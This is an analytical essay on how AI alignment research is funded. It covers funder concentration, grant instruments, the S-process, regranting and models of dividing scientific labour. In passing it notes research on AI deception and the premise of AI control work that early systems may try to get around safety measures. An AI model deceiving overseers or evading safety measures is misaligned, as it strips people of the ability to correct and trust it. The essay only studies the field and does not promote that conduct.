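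Transformer gives a fair amount of evidence that alignment researchers have isolated themselves. Many publish first on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, rather than in journals or at conferences. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Funders and researchers in the San Francisco area are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Transformer was not especially gentle on this subject, though it had some reason to be, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

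David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that alignment researchers outside universities had given him three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The first would have worried Polanyi most, because the chain of neighbours he described breaks when researchers want to hear only from colleagues.

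The harm is visible in at least one research agenda, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, component by component, how a model computes its answers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. He is one critic and has priorities of his own, so his view is weak evidence about what caused the surge. The complaint about reinvention is stronger, because it comes from people who know the older methods.

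Researchers can reasonably defend working this way because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field. Researchers across machine learning now read one another's work as preprints, before any referee has seen it. This probably improves what Polanyi called mutual adjustment, since researchers see each new result within days and can respond to it. But quick publication does not provide the outside judgement of the work's quality that a funder would need in order to defer to it.

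The conference record makes the field look less isolated. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% of accepted papers (about 35) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,290) in 2025. Referees at general machine learning conferences approved most of these papers, and presumably few of those referees depend on Coefficient Giving. The unqualified claim that the field has no independent scientific opinion is therefore out of date.

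Conference acceptance gives a funder good evidence that a paper is accurate but little evidence that it's important. Silva found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a standard set of test questions, and that only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. A referee can check that a new method improves a score and accept the paper without deciding whether the improvement will make a much more capable system any safer, which is a harder question that the funder does need to answer.

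AI ethics is the most obvious neighbouring field that could help with importance. Its researchers study the harms AI already does to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by the keywords it matched, then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper.

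Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Randomly shuffling the labels did not produce separation like this, so chance is a poor explanation. Very few people and papers connect the two fields. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7%.

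This is a real gap in Polanyi's chain, but the study probably makes it look wider than it is. It found that 51% of the authors on its map had published work matching keywords from both fields, but its main result seems to leave these people out or assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within the group, which gives exactly 83.1% overall if every author on the map belongs to only one group. They also define safety broadly enough to include work on robustness, which Silva puts in a separate class when it concerns narrow or deployed models. They leave out preprints, where much alignment research appears.

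Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of the overlapping competence Polanyi had in mind, since a crystallographer can judge a chemist's paper without ever writing one with him. Safety and ethics researchers could judge each other's work on shared subjects, such as how to make a model's decisions understandable to people. Their disagreements are often about priorities. Some ethics researchers think that work on extinction takes attention from present injustice, and some safety researchers find ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system. Overlapping competence can't settle a dispute about priorities, because both sides may understand the work and still value it differently.

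Alignment research therefore partly meets Polanyi's requirements. Many competent outside judges can assess an interpretability method or a defence against misuse, and a funder could consult them. Few can assess theoretical work on systems far more capable than today's, and many of those few have at some point applied to the same handful of donors for money. A funder there has little choice but to use its own judgement, so that judgement matters a great deal.

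### How much choice each kind of grant leaves

A funder takes away a researcher's choice of problem only if its grants specify the problem, even when nobody can replace the funder and no outsider can correct its opinions. Only some grants specify the problem. The table lists five ways of paying for research, starting with the one that leaves the researcher the most choice.

| Instrument | Who chooses the problem | Whose approval the researcher needs |
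|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted support | The researcher's organisation, even after the grant | The funder's, for the organisation as a whole |
| Regranting | Usually the researcher | That of any one of several people with budgets |
| Open call | The researcher, before applying | That of one selection panel |
| Call listing topics | The funder chooses the area, the researcher the project | That of one panel, which also checks the fit with its list |
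| Organisation founded at a funder's prompting | The funder | The funder's, before the organisation exists |

Unrestricted support directs research least, because the recipient can drop a problem the week after the money arrives. Nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025 were for "general support", either of an organisation or of a named person's research. But an organisation that has a one-year grant and needs another is less free in practice, because it knows the funder will soon look at what it has done.

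Regranting ranks above an open call, even though both let researchers propose anything, because more people can independently approve a proposal. A researcher turned down by one regrantor can try another, whereas one turned down by a panel has to wait for the next round.

Researchers have the least choice of problem when a funder prompts the founding of their organisation. Suppose a funder decides that the field lacks a certain kind of test, looks for a director who could build it, and pays the start-up costs. The director takes on a problem the funder picked before the job existed. Other prompting leaves more choice. In 2023 Joel Becker, who had a regranting budget from the funding platform Manifund, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long already had the projects in mind, and he founded an organisation, Eleos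 AI, about a year later.

The table ranks how free researchers are once they are funded, but it doesn't measure how a funder affects a field by selecting among researchers who have already chosen their agendas. Suppose 50 groups want support, 25 working on one agenda and 25 on another, and a funder who believes in the first agenda gives unrestricted grants to 20 of the groups working on it and to nobody else. All 20 directors are completely free to choose their work, yet every researcher the funder pays works on the agenda it prefers. A funder can direct a field this way without telling any researcher what to do. Checking the wording of the grants wouldn't reveal this, but applying Polanyi's condition would, because he asks whether the selection followed scientific opinion.

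### The 2025 call for proposals

The clearest example of a call listing topics is the one that Open Philanthropy ran until April 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million each, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. The areas fell into five clusters:

- attacking AI systems in order to find their failures;
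- studying deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour;
- making models' internal workings visible;
- building theories that predict behaviour from first principles;
- a residual group of alternative approaches.

Open Philanthropy put a star beside its eight favourite research areas and a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar. Those three were more transparent kinds of language model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new agendas for aligning systems beyond human ability. It encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid these and ideally pick a starred one. A separate page listed eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each area.

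This is mild direction, and it affects some researchers more than others. A researcher who already had an agenda would check whether the list included it. But the call also invited people who had "barely thought about" any of the topics, and for them the stars and suggested projects could easily determine what they worked on for the next two years. Newcomers don't have to give up a problem of their own to follow such advice, but a fast-growing field is made up largely of recent newcomers, so advising the undecided can shape it more than putting pressure on people already there.

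Open Philanthropy described the listed areas as "biased toward" those its grant evaluators knew, not as the objectively most important ones. It expected to fund some work outside the list, and it pointed applicants to other funders. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, so an applicant could propose an unlisted idea in an afternoon. Grants were typically between $50,000 and $5 million and ranged from computing expenses to general support for existing organisations and start-up money for new ones. A single call could leave one recipient almost free to choose its own research and restrict another to a particular experiment.

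The jigsaw argument has little force against a funder that names an area and lets researchers choose the steps. It matters more that the people who drew up the list would also choose the winners. If their knowledge of the field was narrow, nothing later in the procedure would have corrected for it, because they would have used the same knowledge to judge which proposals looked promising.

### How the S-process works

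The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to avoid depending on one set of evaluators. It distributes Jaan Tallinn's money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". The blogger Zvi (2024), who has evaluated applications as one of the fund's recommenders, describes the process in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*.

An applicant first needs a speculation grant, a small early payment from one of a group of trusted people. Those who get at least $10,000 go on to the main round. Each recommender then estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation gets more. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender controls. A program then goes round the recommenders, each time allocating $1,000 from one person's budget to the application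 that person values most, given the money already allocated. It stops when all the budgets are spent.

A small example shows the effect of taking turns. Ana, Ben and Cho are recommenders with $200,000 each, and the program moves $100,000 at a time. A theory group and a training course can each use $200,000, and a laboratory can use $400,000. The numbers below are the value each recommender puts on each successive $100,000 an organisation receives.

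| | Theory group | Laboratory | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ben | 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Cho | 0, 0 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 9, 7 |

Ana goes first and funds the theory group, which she values at 8. Ben funds the laboratory and Cho the training course. On the second turn, Ana values another $100,000 for the theory group at 7 and the laboratory's next $100,000 at only 2, so she funds the theory group again. Ben and Cho also fund the same organisations again, so each organisation ends with $200,000.

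Suppose the three judges had averaged their scores and funded the highest averages. The laboratory's four portions would average 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the course's two about 4.7 and 3.7. The theory group's best portion would average 2.7, too low to be funded. The laboratory would get $400,000, the course $200,000 and the theory group nothing, although one judge thought funding it was the best use of the money available.

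The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends its process to favour things that at least one recommender is excited about over things that everyone likes. In 2025 twelve recommenders worked in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and a simulated thirteenth recommender used the average of all their estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the Freedom track, $46,000 from the Main track and nothing from the Fairness track or the simulated recommender. But most of that money was a matching pledge, which the institute could collect only by raising the same amount elsewhere. The fund also recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio that at least two recommenders publicly disowned.

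The process spreads judgement only to a limited extent, because Tallinn picks the recommenders and sets their budgets. If he had given Ana nothing and divided her $200,000 between Ben and Cho, the theory group would have got nothing. He can also depart from the results at the end. The early payments largely determine which applications are evaluated, since more than 95% of those evaluated in past rounds had received one. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the people who approve these payments. Three new rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are meant to reach organisations that earlier rounds would not have supported, but they add causes and hardly widen the range of alignment research.

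Time is another limit. Zvi had well over 100 applications to consider, and roughly $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most applications once, and felt most confident when somebody he trusted was on a project or vouched for it. He asks himself whether this favours insiders over outsiders and answers "Oh, hell yes". Twelve judges are less independent of one another if they rely on the same acquaintances. But Zvi deliberately gave more weight to organisations that other funders would find hard to understand, and less to well-known ones that could raise money elsewhere. This is close to Polanyi's mutual adjustment, except that funders rather than scientists adjust to one another.

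### Lightcone Commons

When Tallinn uses the S-process, many judges help decide where one donor's money goes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong and helped build the S-process, announced a platform that applies similar software to many donors at once (*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka 2026). He expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million.

Each donor on the platform ranks projects in the order they would fund them, or names the evaluators whose recommendations they would follow. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor with $1 million to give wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, and another with $3 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. The first donor pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second donor also pays the remaining $50,000.

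No donor or evaluator can block a grant that another donor wants to make. This protects unpopular work better than the S-process does, because no single person sets everyone's budget. A large donor who dislikes a project can only decline to help fund it. Habryka also plans to let donors give selected people budgets for immediate grants. The next funding round would repay that money if it supported the same projects.

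Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who guides $1 million receives $20,000. The fee pays people for work that many of them would otherwise do in the evenings. It also gives them a reason to recommend what the biggest donors already like, since an evaluator with unusual taste and no followers earns nothing. Whether this matters depends on how many donors have unusual taste too.

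### Regranting and the first money for Timaeus

Manifund (2026), in an appeal for its regranting programme, reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, an average of about $154,000 each. Its main argument for part-time grantmakers is that many people know of one or two good opportunities that a foundation has not noticed, so their first $100,000 of grants may do more good than a professional's last $100,000.

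Its main example is Timaeus, which began as a six-month project in developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training. Four regrantors gave the project its first funding in August 2023, $143,000 in total. About $455,000 more came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process that autumn. Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million.

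In a separate post that treats donations like investments, Manifund (2026) credits Timaeus with a fifth of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting programme had spent. The one-fifth share is a guess, and using a tenth instead would halve the return.

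A more serious problem, for anyone who values independent judgement, is that the calculation measures the regrantors' success by how much money Coefficient Giving later gave. A regrantor who backed excellent work that Coefficient Giving never funded would score zero. If donors allocate future budgets by this measure, as Manifund suggests they might, regrantors will learn to predict what the largest funder likes, and the programme will end up scouting for that funder.

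Timaeus is still good evidence for the more modest claim that early money can help a project start sooner. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the money let Timaeus start months earlier than it otherwise could have. A larger funder might well have supported it anyway, since one did within a few months. But larger funders often wait to see whether someone else will pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken", and a person with a small budget and no committee can end the wait by funding the project first.

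### Spreading judgement and spreading administration

All of these arrangements involve more people in giving money away, but not all of them involve more people in deciding where it goes. An arrangement spreads judgement if a grant can go out even when the main funder's staff think it's a poor idea. Otherwise it spreads only the administrative work.

Regranting passes the test within the limits of each regrantor's budget. Lightcone Commons also passes for donors who bring their own opinions and money. The S-process passes in most cases because Tallinn lets recommenders support projects he might not, although he chooses the recommenders and makes the final decision. Matching pledges partly pass, since the original donor must approve the organisation but outsiders decide whether it gets the money.

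When a funder publishes a list of topics and invites proposals, it keeps control over what gets funded. The call usefully recruits hundreds of people to think up projects, but the same staff write the list and pick the winners. Adding grant investigators to a single team lets it read more proposals, but mostly leaves control in the same hands. New organisations founded at a funder's prompting add directors and payrolls, but nobody who can overrule the funder. Fiscal sponsors, the charities that receive and hold money for projects without legal status of their own, only handle administration. Several of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants go through one such sponsor, Ashgro, which has no part in choosing them.

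The sums that most clearly pass the test are small. About $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Manifund's regrantors bring the total to $31 million, under 6% of that year's philanthropic giving. The 2025 call alone was meant to distribute more than that in five months.

A topic list can pass the test. Coefficient Giving could ask researchers it doesn't fund to write part of the next list, or let each of several outside reviewers approve one proposal that its own staff would reject. With ten reviewers and an average grant of $400,000, the second option would cost $4 million, a tenth of the 2025 call.

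## Whether a dominant funder narrows the range of approaches

A funder that lets outsiders overrule its staff will fund some projects its staff think are bad. This is worthwhile only if the staff alone would fund too few approaches. The number of approaches is easy to overestimate, because even dozens of organisations may all rely on the same assumptions.

Suppose ten groups share an assumption about AI systems that has a 70% chance of being true. Each group's method has an independent 50% chance of working if the assumption is true, and no chance if it is false. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 69.9%, and adding ten more groups that share the assumption can't raise it above 70%. But if five of the original ten switched to a different assumption, also 70% likely to be true and independent of the first, the chance would rise to about 90%.

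### What alignment researchers assume

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the field's research agendas and, for many of them, the assumptions behind the work, who funds it and roughly how many people do it. The largest group works on what the review calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs. Arb Research estimates that this group has more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in AI companies. Their approach depends on several assumptions, including that AI will improve smoothly, that a model can't deceive people well without practice, and that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want.

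Researchers in AI control start from nearly the opposite assumption, that early powerful systems are already trying to get around safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. If a new model turns out to deceive easily, much of iterative alignment will fail, but control researchers have planned for that. The field therefore does not rest on a single assumption, though effort is spread very unevenly. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has somewhere between 10 and 50 full-time staff.

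Philanthropists did not cause most of this unevenness. Companies employ most of the people working on iterative alignment, and they would want well-behaved models even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Coefficient Giving helps fund unlearning, alongside the MacArthur Foundation and the British and Canadian government institutes, so in this case its money makes the field a little broader. Company leaders may not choose every topic either. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

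The review has a bias that matters here. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to explain, of the kind one can write a paper about. Early, half-formed ideas are the ones a dominant funder is most likely to miss, and the review is likely to miss them too. (Coefficient Giving also paid for it.)

Founders started 24 AI safety organisations in 2024, more than in any other year on record, and seven in 2025. This growth has made the field somewhat more varied, but at least six of the recent organisations study the internal computations of models: Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research. Their methods differ, but all six depend on people being able to learn enough from a very capable model's internals to predict what it will do. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025,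 is trying to build an AI system that has no goals of its own and can oversee systems that do. It probably adds more variety than a seventh group studying model internals would.

### Kitcher's division of labour

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, examines how a community should divide its researchers when one approach looks better than another. Kitcher begins with chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until an experiment reverses the numbers. The chemists are all perfectly rational, so they all switch theories at once. Although each of them has followed the evidence, the whole community has worked on a single theory, both before and after the experiment, when the other was almost as well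 supported. A "philosopher-monarch" directing the chemists would have kept some of them on each theory.

Kitcher then considers two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If *n* people use a method, the chance that it succeeds is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success towards *p*. Each new person adds less than the one before, so once enough people are using the better method, the next researcher will do more good by joining the few on the worse one.

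In this example, 100 researchers are split between two independent approaches, and *k* is 1/20. One approach has a ceiling of 0.6 and the other 0.3. With 60 people, the better approach succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−3)), or 57.0%. With the remaining 40, the other succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−2)), or 25.9%. Both fail 31.8% of the time, so the community succeeds 68.2% of the time. The table compares this split with two others and shows the results if everybody swaps the two ceilings by mistake.

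| On the favoured approach | On the other | Success if the ranking is right | Success if the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% | 29.8% |
| 72 | 28 | 67.8% | 61.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 68.2% | 65.6% |

The best split is about 63 to 37, but to the nearest tenth of a percentage point it does no better than 60 to 40. Putting everyone on the favoured approach loses about nine points if the ranking is right and 36 if it is wrong.

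A single funder could choose the 60/40 split, and should do so even if it is certain that the favoured approach is twice as promising. With these numbers, a sensible funder would only put all 100 people on one approach if it gave the other a ceiling of about 1% or less. The narrowness in this example therefore comes from overconfidently treating a worse approach as hopeless, which does more damage when the funder is larger.

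Smaller donors can undo much of that damage. If Coefficient Giving paid for 72 of the 100 researchers, in line with its share of the money in 2025, and put them all on the favoured approach, other donors could pay the remaining 28 to work on the neglected one. The middle row of the table shows the result, which is nearly as good as the best split when the ranking is right, and more than twice as good as putting all 100 on the favoured approach when the ranking is wrong. If the smaller donors copied the large one, the result would be the top row. Small donors should therefore look closely at work the largest funder has turned down, although the funder will have rejected some of it for good reason.

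The size of the field also matters. With fewer than about 25 researchers, the same formula puts everyone on the better approach, because the first few people working on it do so much good. That partly excuses narrowness when alignment was a tiny field, but it is a weaker excuse now that the field has grown. Researchers posted 351 AI safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, counting each paper once.

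All of this assumes the approaches are independent. Splitting 100 people between two ways of training a model on human feedback would protect the field far less than splitting them between approaches with different assumptions.

### What researchers do when nobody assigns them

Researchers who choose their own approaches can crowd into one just as badly as researchers under a confident director. If 100 researchers each pick the approach most likely to succeed and ignore what the others are doing, they all pick the same one.

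Kitcher's remedy relies on selfish motives. Suppose the researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone working on a successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. Each person on a crowded approach then has a smaller chance of winning, so some will switch to the other one. With the numbers above, they stop moving when 72 people are on the favoured approach and 28 on the other. The prize-seekers do much better than the high-minded researchers, without anyone planning how to divide them.

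In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats this custom as a way to spread researchers across research programmes. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first, as when scientists are trying to find the structure of a molecule. Alignment fits this condition less well, because a developer with one method for making a system safe would still find a second very valuable if it worked for different reasons, in case the first failed. The usual rewards of science probably give researchers too little reason to look for that second method.

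In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) later examined ways the priority rule might fail to get scientists working on the right things.

A dominant funder can also weaken the incentive to work on neglected approaches. Kitcher's prize-seekers can afford to move to the neglected approach because their salaries do not depend on which approach they choose. If the largest funder pays only for the favoured approach, a researcher may see that the other is less crowded but be unable to live on a 28th share of a possible prize. The incentive to correct the funder's mistake then works only on people with another source of income.

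On the other hand, a large funder can move several researchers to a neglected approach at once, which independent researchers can't do by acting alone. Kitcher also considers approaches that achieve almost nothing until enough people join. Suppose both approaches work like this, and each reaches its maximum chance of success with 30 people. If all 100 researchers start on the favoured approach, nobody will leave alone, because one person on the other approach has almost no chance of success. If eight moved together, others would find it worth following until about 33 had moved, and the community's chance of success would rise from 60% to 72%.

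Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy", such as a laboratory director's power to change the direction of a whole group of students, can make a community more flexible. A foundation that pays eight people to start an unfashionable laboratory has the same effect. Coefficient Giving's habit of prompting people to found organisations could therefore widen the field's range of approaches, depending on which organisations it prompts them to found.

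These models are very simple. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's versions because their results do not hold up well under small changes in the assumptions. Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* instead treats research approaches as points on a landscape, where scientists learn which points are high only by exploring. That is closer to alignment research, where nobody knows the ceilings and the best approach may not be on anyone's list. The exact percentages in the table are therefore not very reliable. The general argument assumes only that extra researchers on one approach eventually help less and that the ranking might be wrong, and both assumptions seem safe.

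### Agreeing too soon

Researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds from the start, but real researchers learn them as they go, so early results can also mislead them. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists choosing between a familiar method and a new one that might be better or worse. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks best, then revises their opinion based on their own results and those of some colleagues. If the new method is better but by chance does badly early on, everyone who hears about those results may abandon it, and then no one produces any evidence that could change their minds.

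Zollman found that, in some conditions, a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. Unlucky results in one place did not reach everyone, so someone kept testing the alternatives, but the community took longer to reach a conclusion. Later simulations suggest that the advantage mostly disappears when the problem is easy, and that a community can also stay divided for too long. Ideally, researchers in a field disagree for long enough to test the alternatives and then reach agreement.

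Research on stomach ulcers is a real example of a field dropping a correct idea. Researchers proposed in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and for decades this idea competed with the theory that excess acid was to blame. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. His study was large and careful, so nearly everyone dropped the idea. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

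Research on bacteria and ulcers stopped because good scientists responded sensibly to Palmer's persuasive study, not because a donor closed it down. But a dominant funder can spread an error in the same way. If its staff had found Palmer convincing, they would have stopped paying even the researchers who doubted his stain. It could also have corrected the error very cheaply by paying one laboratory to repeat the study with a different stain. Polanyi's view that mutual adjustment works best when everyone can see everyone else's progress seems a little too optimistic here.

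### Where Open Philanthropy's technical grants went

The best-known evidence of narrowness comes from Open Philanthropy's public grants database. Near the end of 2024, a reader sorted that year's technical AI safety grants by topic and found that 68% of the $28 million recorded had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Other technical grants had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million.

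The count's author spent a few hours on it, classified most grants by their names alone, and expected to have made mistakes. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that two months of the year remained and that the website did not yet show some approved grants. A commenter added that the funder also paid for a lot of training and recruitment in technical safety under a separate heading.

The final total for 2024 was about $40 million. Evaluations received between 48% and 78% of it, depending on how much of the missing $12 million went to them, so about half or more of the technical money went to one kind of work. The recorded evaluation grants are a smaller share, 11%, of a broader total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and training together at $168 million.

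Evaluations can also serve people with very different views about how fast AI will progress. In its call for such projects, Open Philanthropy pointed to agreements under which a developer must pause or add safeguards once its models reach a certain level of ability. People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both accept such an agreement, because those requirements take effect only when a model reaches that level. The argument is reasonable, and it implies that evaluations are a hedge against being wrong about the speed of progress.

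Evaluations offer little protection if funders are wrong about how people will respond, because they make nobody safer unless a company or government acts on the results. The reader who did the count worried that the field would learn exactly when frightening systems had arrived but still be unable to stop them or make them safe. The grantmaker replied that clear results can create the will to pay for safeguards, which is plausible but is also a prediction about how people will behave. Most of the recorded technical grants of 2024 depended on that prediction, so they came close to a monoculture by the definition used here, although the field as a whole did not.

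It is less clear that anyone intended this narrowness. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants for the funder, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical grants too much, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. A short-staffed funder can get through many applications by asking for one kind of proposal and comparing the submissions. Most of the evaluation grants came from one such call. The narrow range of grants in 2024 may reflect a lack of staff as much as a strong opinion about evaluations. If so, hiring more grantmakers would do more to widen the range than arguing about strategy.

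The 2024 percentages are a poor guide to what Coefficient Giving funds now. The 2025 call for proposals was much broader, and technical grants grew sharply that year. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It also launched Project Tailwind, which encourages people to start more ambitious AI safety organisations.

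More money does not guarantee a wider range of approaches. The 2026 grant to Resolution was larger than all the technical grants Coefficient Giving published for 2025. Like the evaluation grants, it may be an excellent use of money, but a funder that makes one very large bet one year and a different one another year can look well diversified over a decade while leaving researchers few options at any given time.

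### The decline of agent foundations

Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what it means for a machine to have beliefs and aims, ideally before anyone builds a powerful one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to this work in 2013 and was the main organization doing it for a decade. In 2024 the institute moved from research to communications and policy. Critics who say Coefficient Giving funds too little theory often cite this kind of work.

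Theory and strategy fell from 67% of the recorded events in the field's history, such as new organisations and important papers, between 2005 and 2013 to 6% between 2024 and mid-2026. The number of theory and strategy events changed little, from six out of nine to about five out of 82. Theory and strategy seem to have stayed small while the rest of the field grew, although the recent period is much shorter and its records are more thorough.

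The largest funder probably followed this change and then reinforced it. Many researchers concluded from large language models that powerful AI would come from training big neural networks rather than from a worked-out theory of agency, and they would have concluded this whoever funded them. The institute also decided on its own to change course. But Open Philanthropy's 2025 call set a higher bar for conceptual work and for entirely new agendas. A theorist deciding whether to stay in the field would have noticed that, and a group like Kitcher's eight people is much harder to reassemble after its members leave than to keep together.

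Interpretability research, by contrast, grew before the large grants arrived. Companies had commercial reasons to study their models, and students could do useful experiments on small ones. Preprints on interpretability rose from about 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while the grants that outsiders can trace specifically to this work total only about $1 million. The true figure is certainly much higher, since many grants support an organisation without naming a topic, and the Resolution grant alone is far larger than that.

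The largest funder has little power to narrow the range of approaches in research that companies or universities also want done. It has far more power over theory, which no company needs for its next product and few university departments teach.

### Grant size and the amyloid hypothesis

Scientists in other fields have argued for years about whether to concentrate research money. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that results per dollar stayed flat or fell as grants got bigger.

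The review is direct evidence about how many people receive money but only indirect evidence about how many give it, since one foundation can make a thousand small grants and a thousand donors can all support the same laboratory. It is therefore stronger evidence against Coefficient Giving's large average grant than against its large share of the funding. Some alignment research may also be an exception, because experiments on advanced models need so much computing power that a small grant would buy nothing useful.

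Alzheimer's research suggests that a field can narrow its range of approaches without a dominant donor. For about thirty years, most of the field has worked on the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the disease begins when fragments of a protein called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported for the health news site STAT on more than two dozen interviews with scientists whose ideas did not fit the hypothesis. They told her that its believers had influenced which papers the leading journals accepted, which scientists won grants and who got tenure.

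No private donor in this field had anything like Coefficient Giving's position in alignment research. The US government's National Institutes of Health supplied much of the money, but it relied heavily on panels of outside scientists to judge applications. This made it very close to the kind of funder Polanyi recommended, one that follows scientific opinion. If Begley's interviewees are right, scientific opinion narrowed the field.

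Their complaint calls for some caution, because scientists who fail to get grants usually think the reviewers were wrong. The amyloid hypothesis has also gained support since 2019. In a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease, the drug lecanemab, which clears amyloid from the brain, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months compared with a placebo. The absolute difference was small, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice it. The reviewers seem to have backed an approach that was partly right and given it too large a share of the researchers. This corresponds to the top row of the table in the worked example, with the ranking correct. The loss is real but hard to see, because nobody knows what the missing 37 people would have found.

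Replacing Coefficient Giving's staff with panels of alignment researchers would not be enough to ensure that a variety of approaches gets funded, because a panel that needs broad agreement to approve a grant may well fund a narrower range than a single eccentric donor would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process protects variety better.

### Wentworth's argument against government money

Bringing in governments, which have much more money, is the obvious way to dilute a dominant donor's influence. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks this would make things worse. In the discussion under his post *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023), he wrote that he would rather the field got no extra money than public money.

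Wentworth bases his argument on what he calls the median researcher problem: the ideas that spread through a field are the ones its typical researchers find convincing, whatever its best researchers think. His example is psychology, where the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, but the typical researcher did not, so bad studies became famous. He then supposes that a government puts $100 billion into alignment. People would arrive with projects that were about alignment in name only, and would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Politicians can't judge the work, so they would defer to the recognised experts, who would now mostly be new arrivals, and grants would go to the work that the new majority admired.

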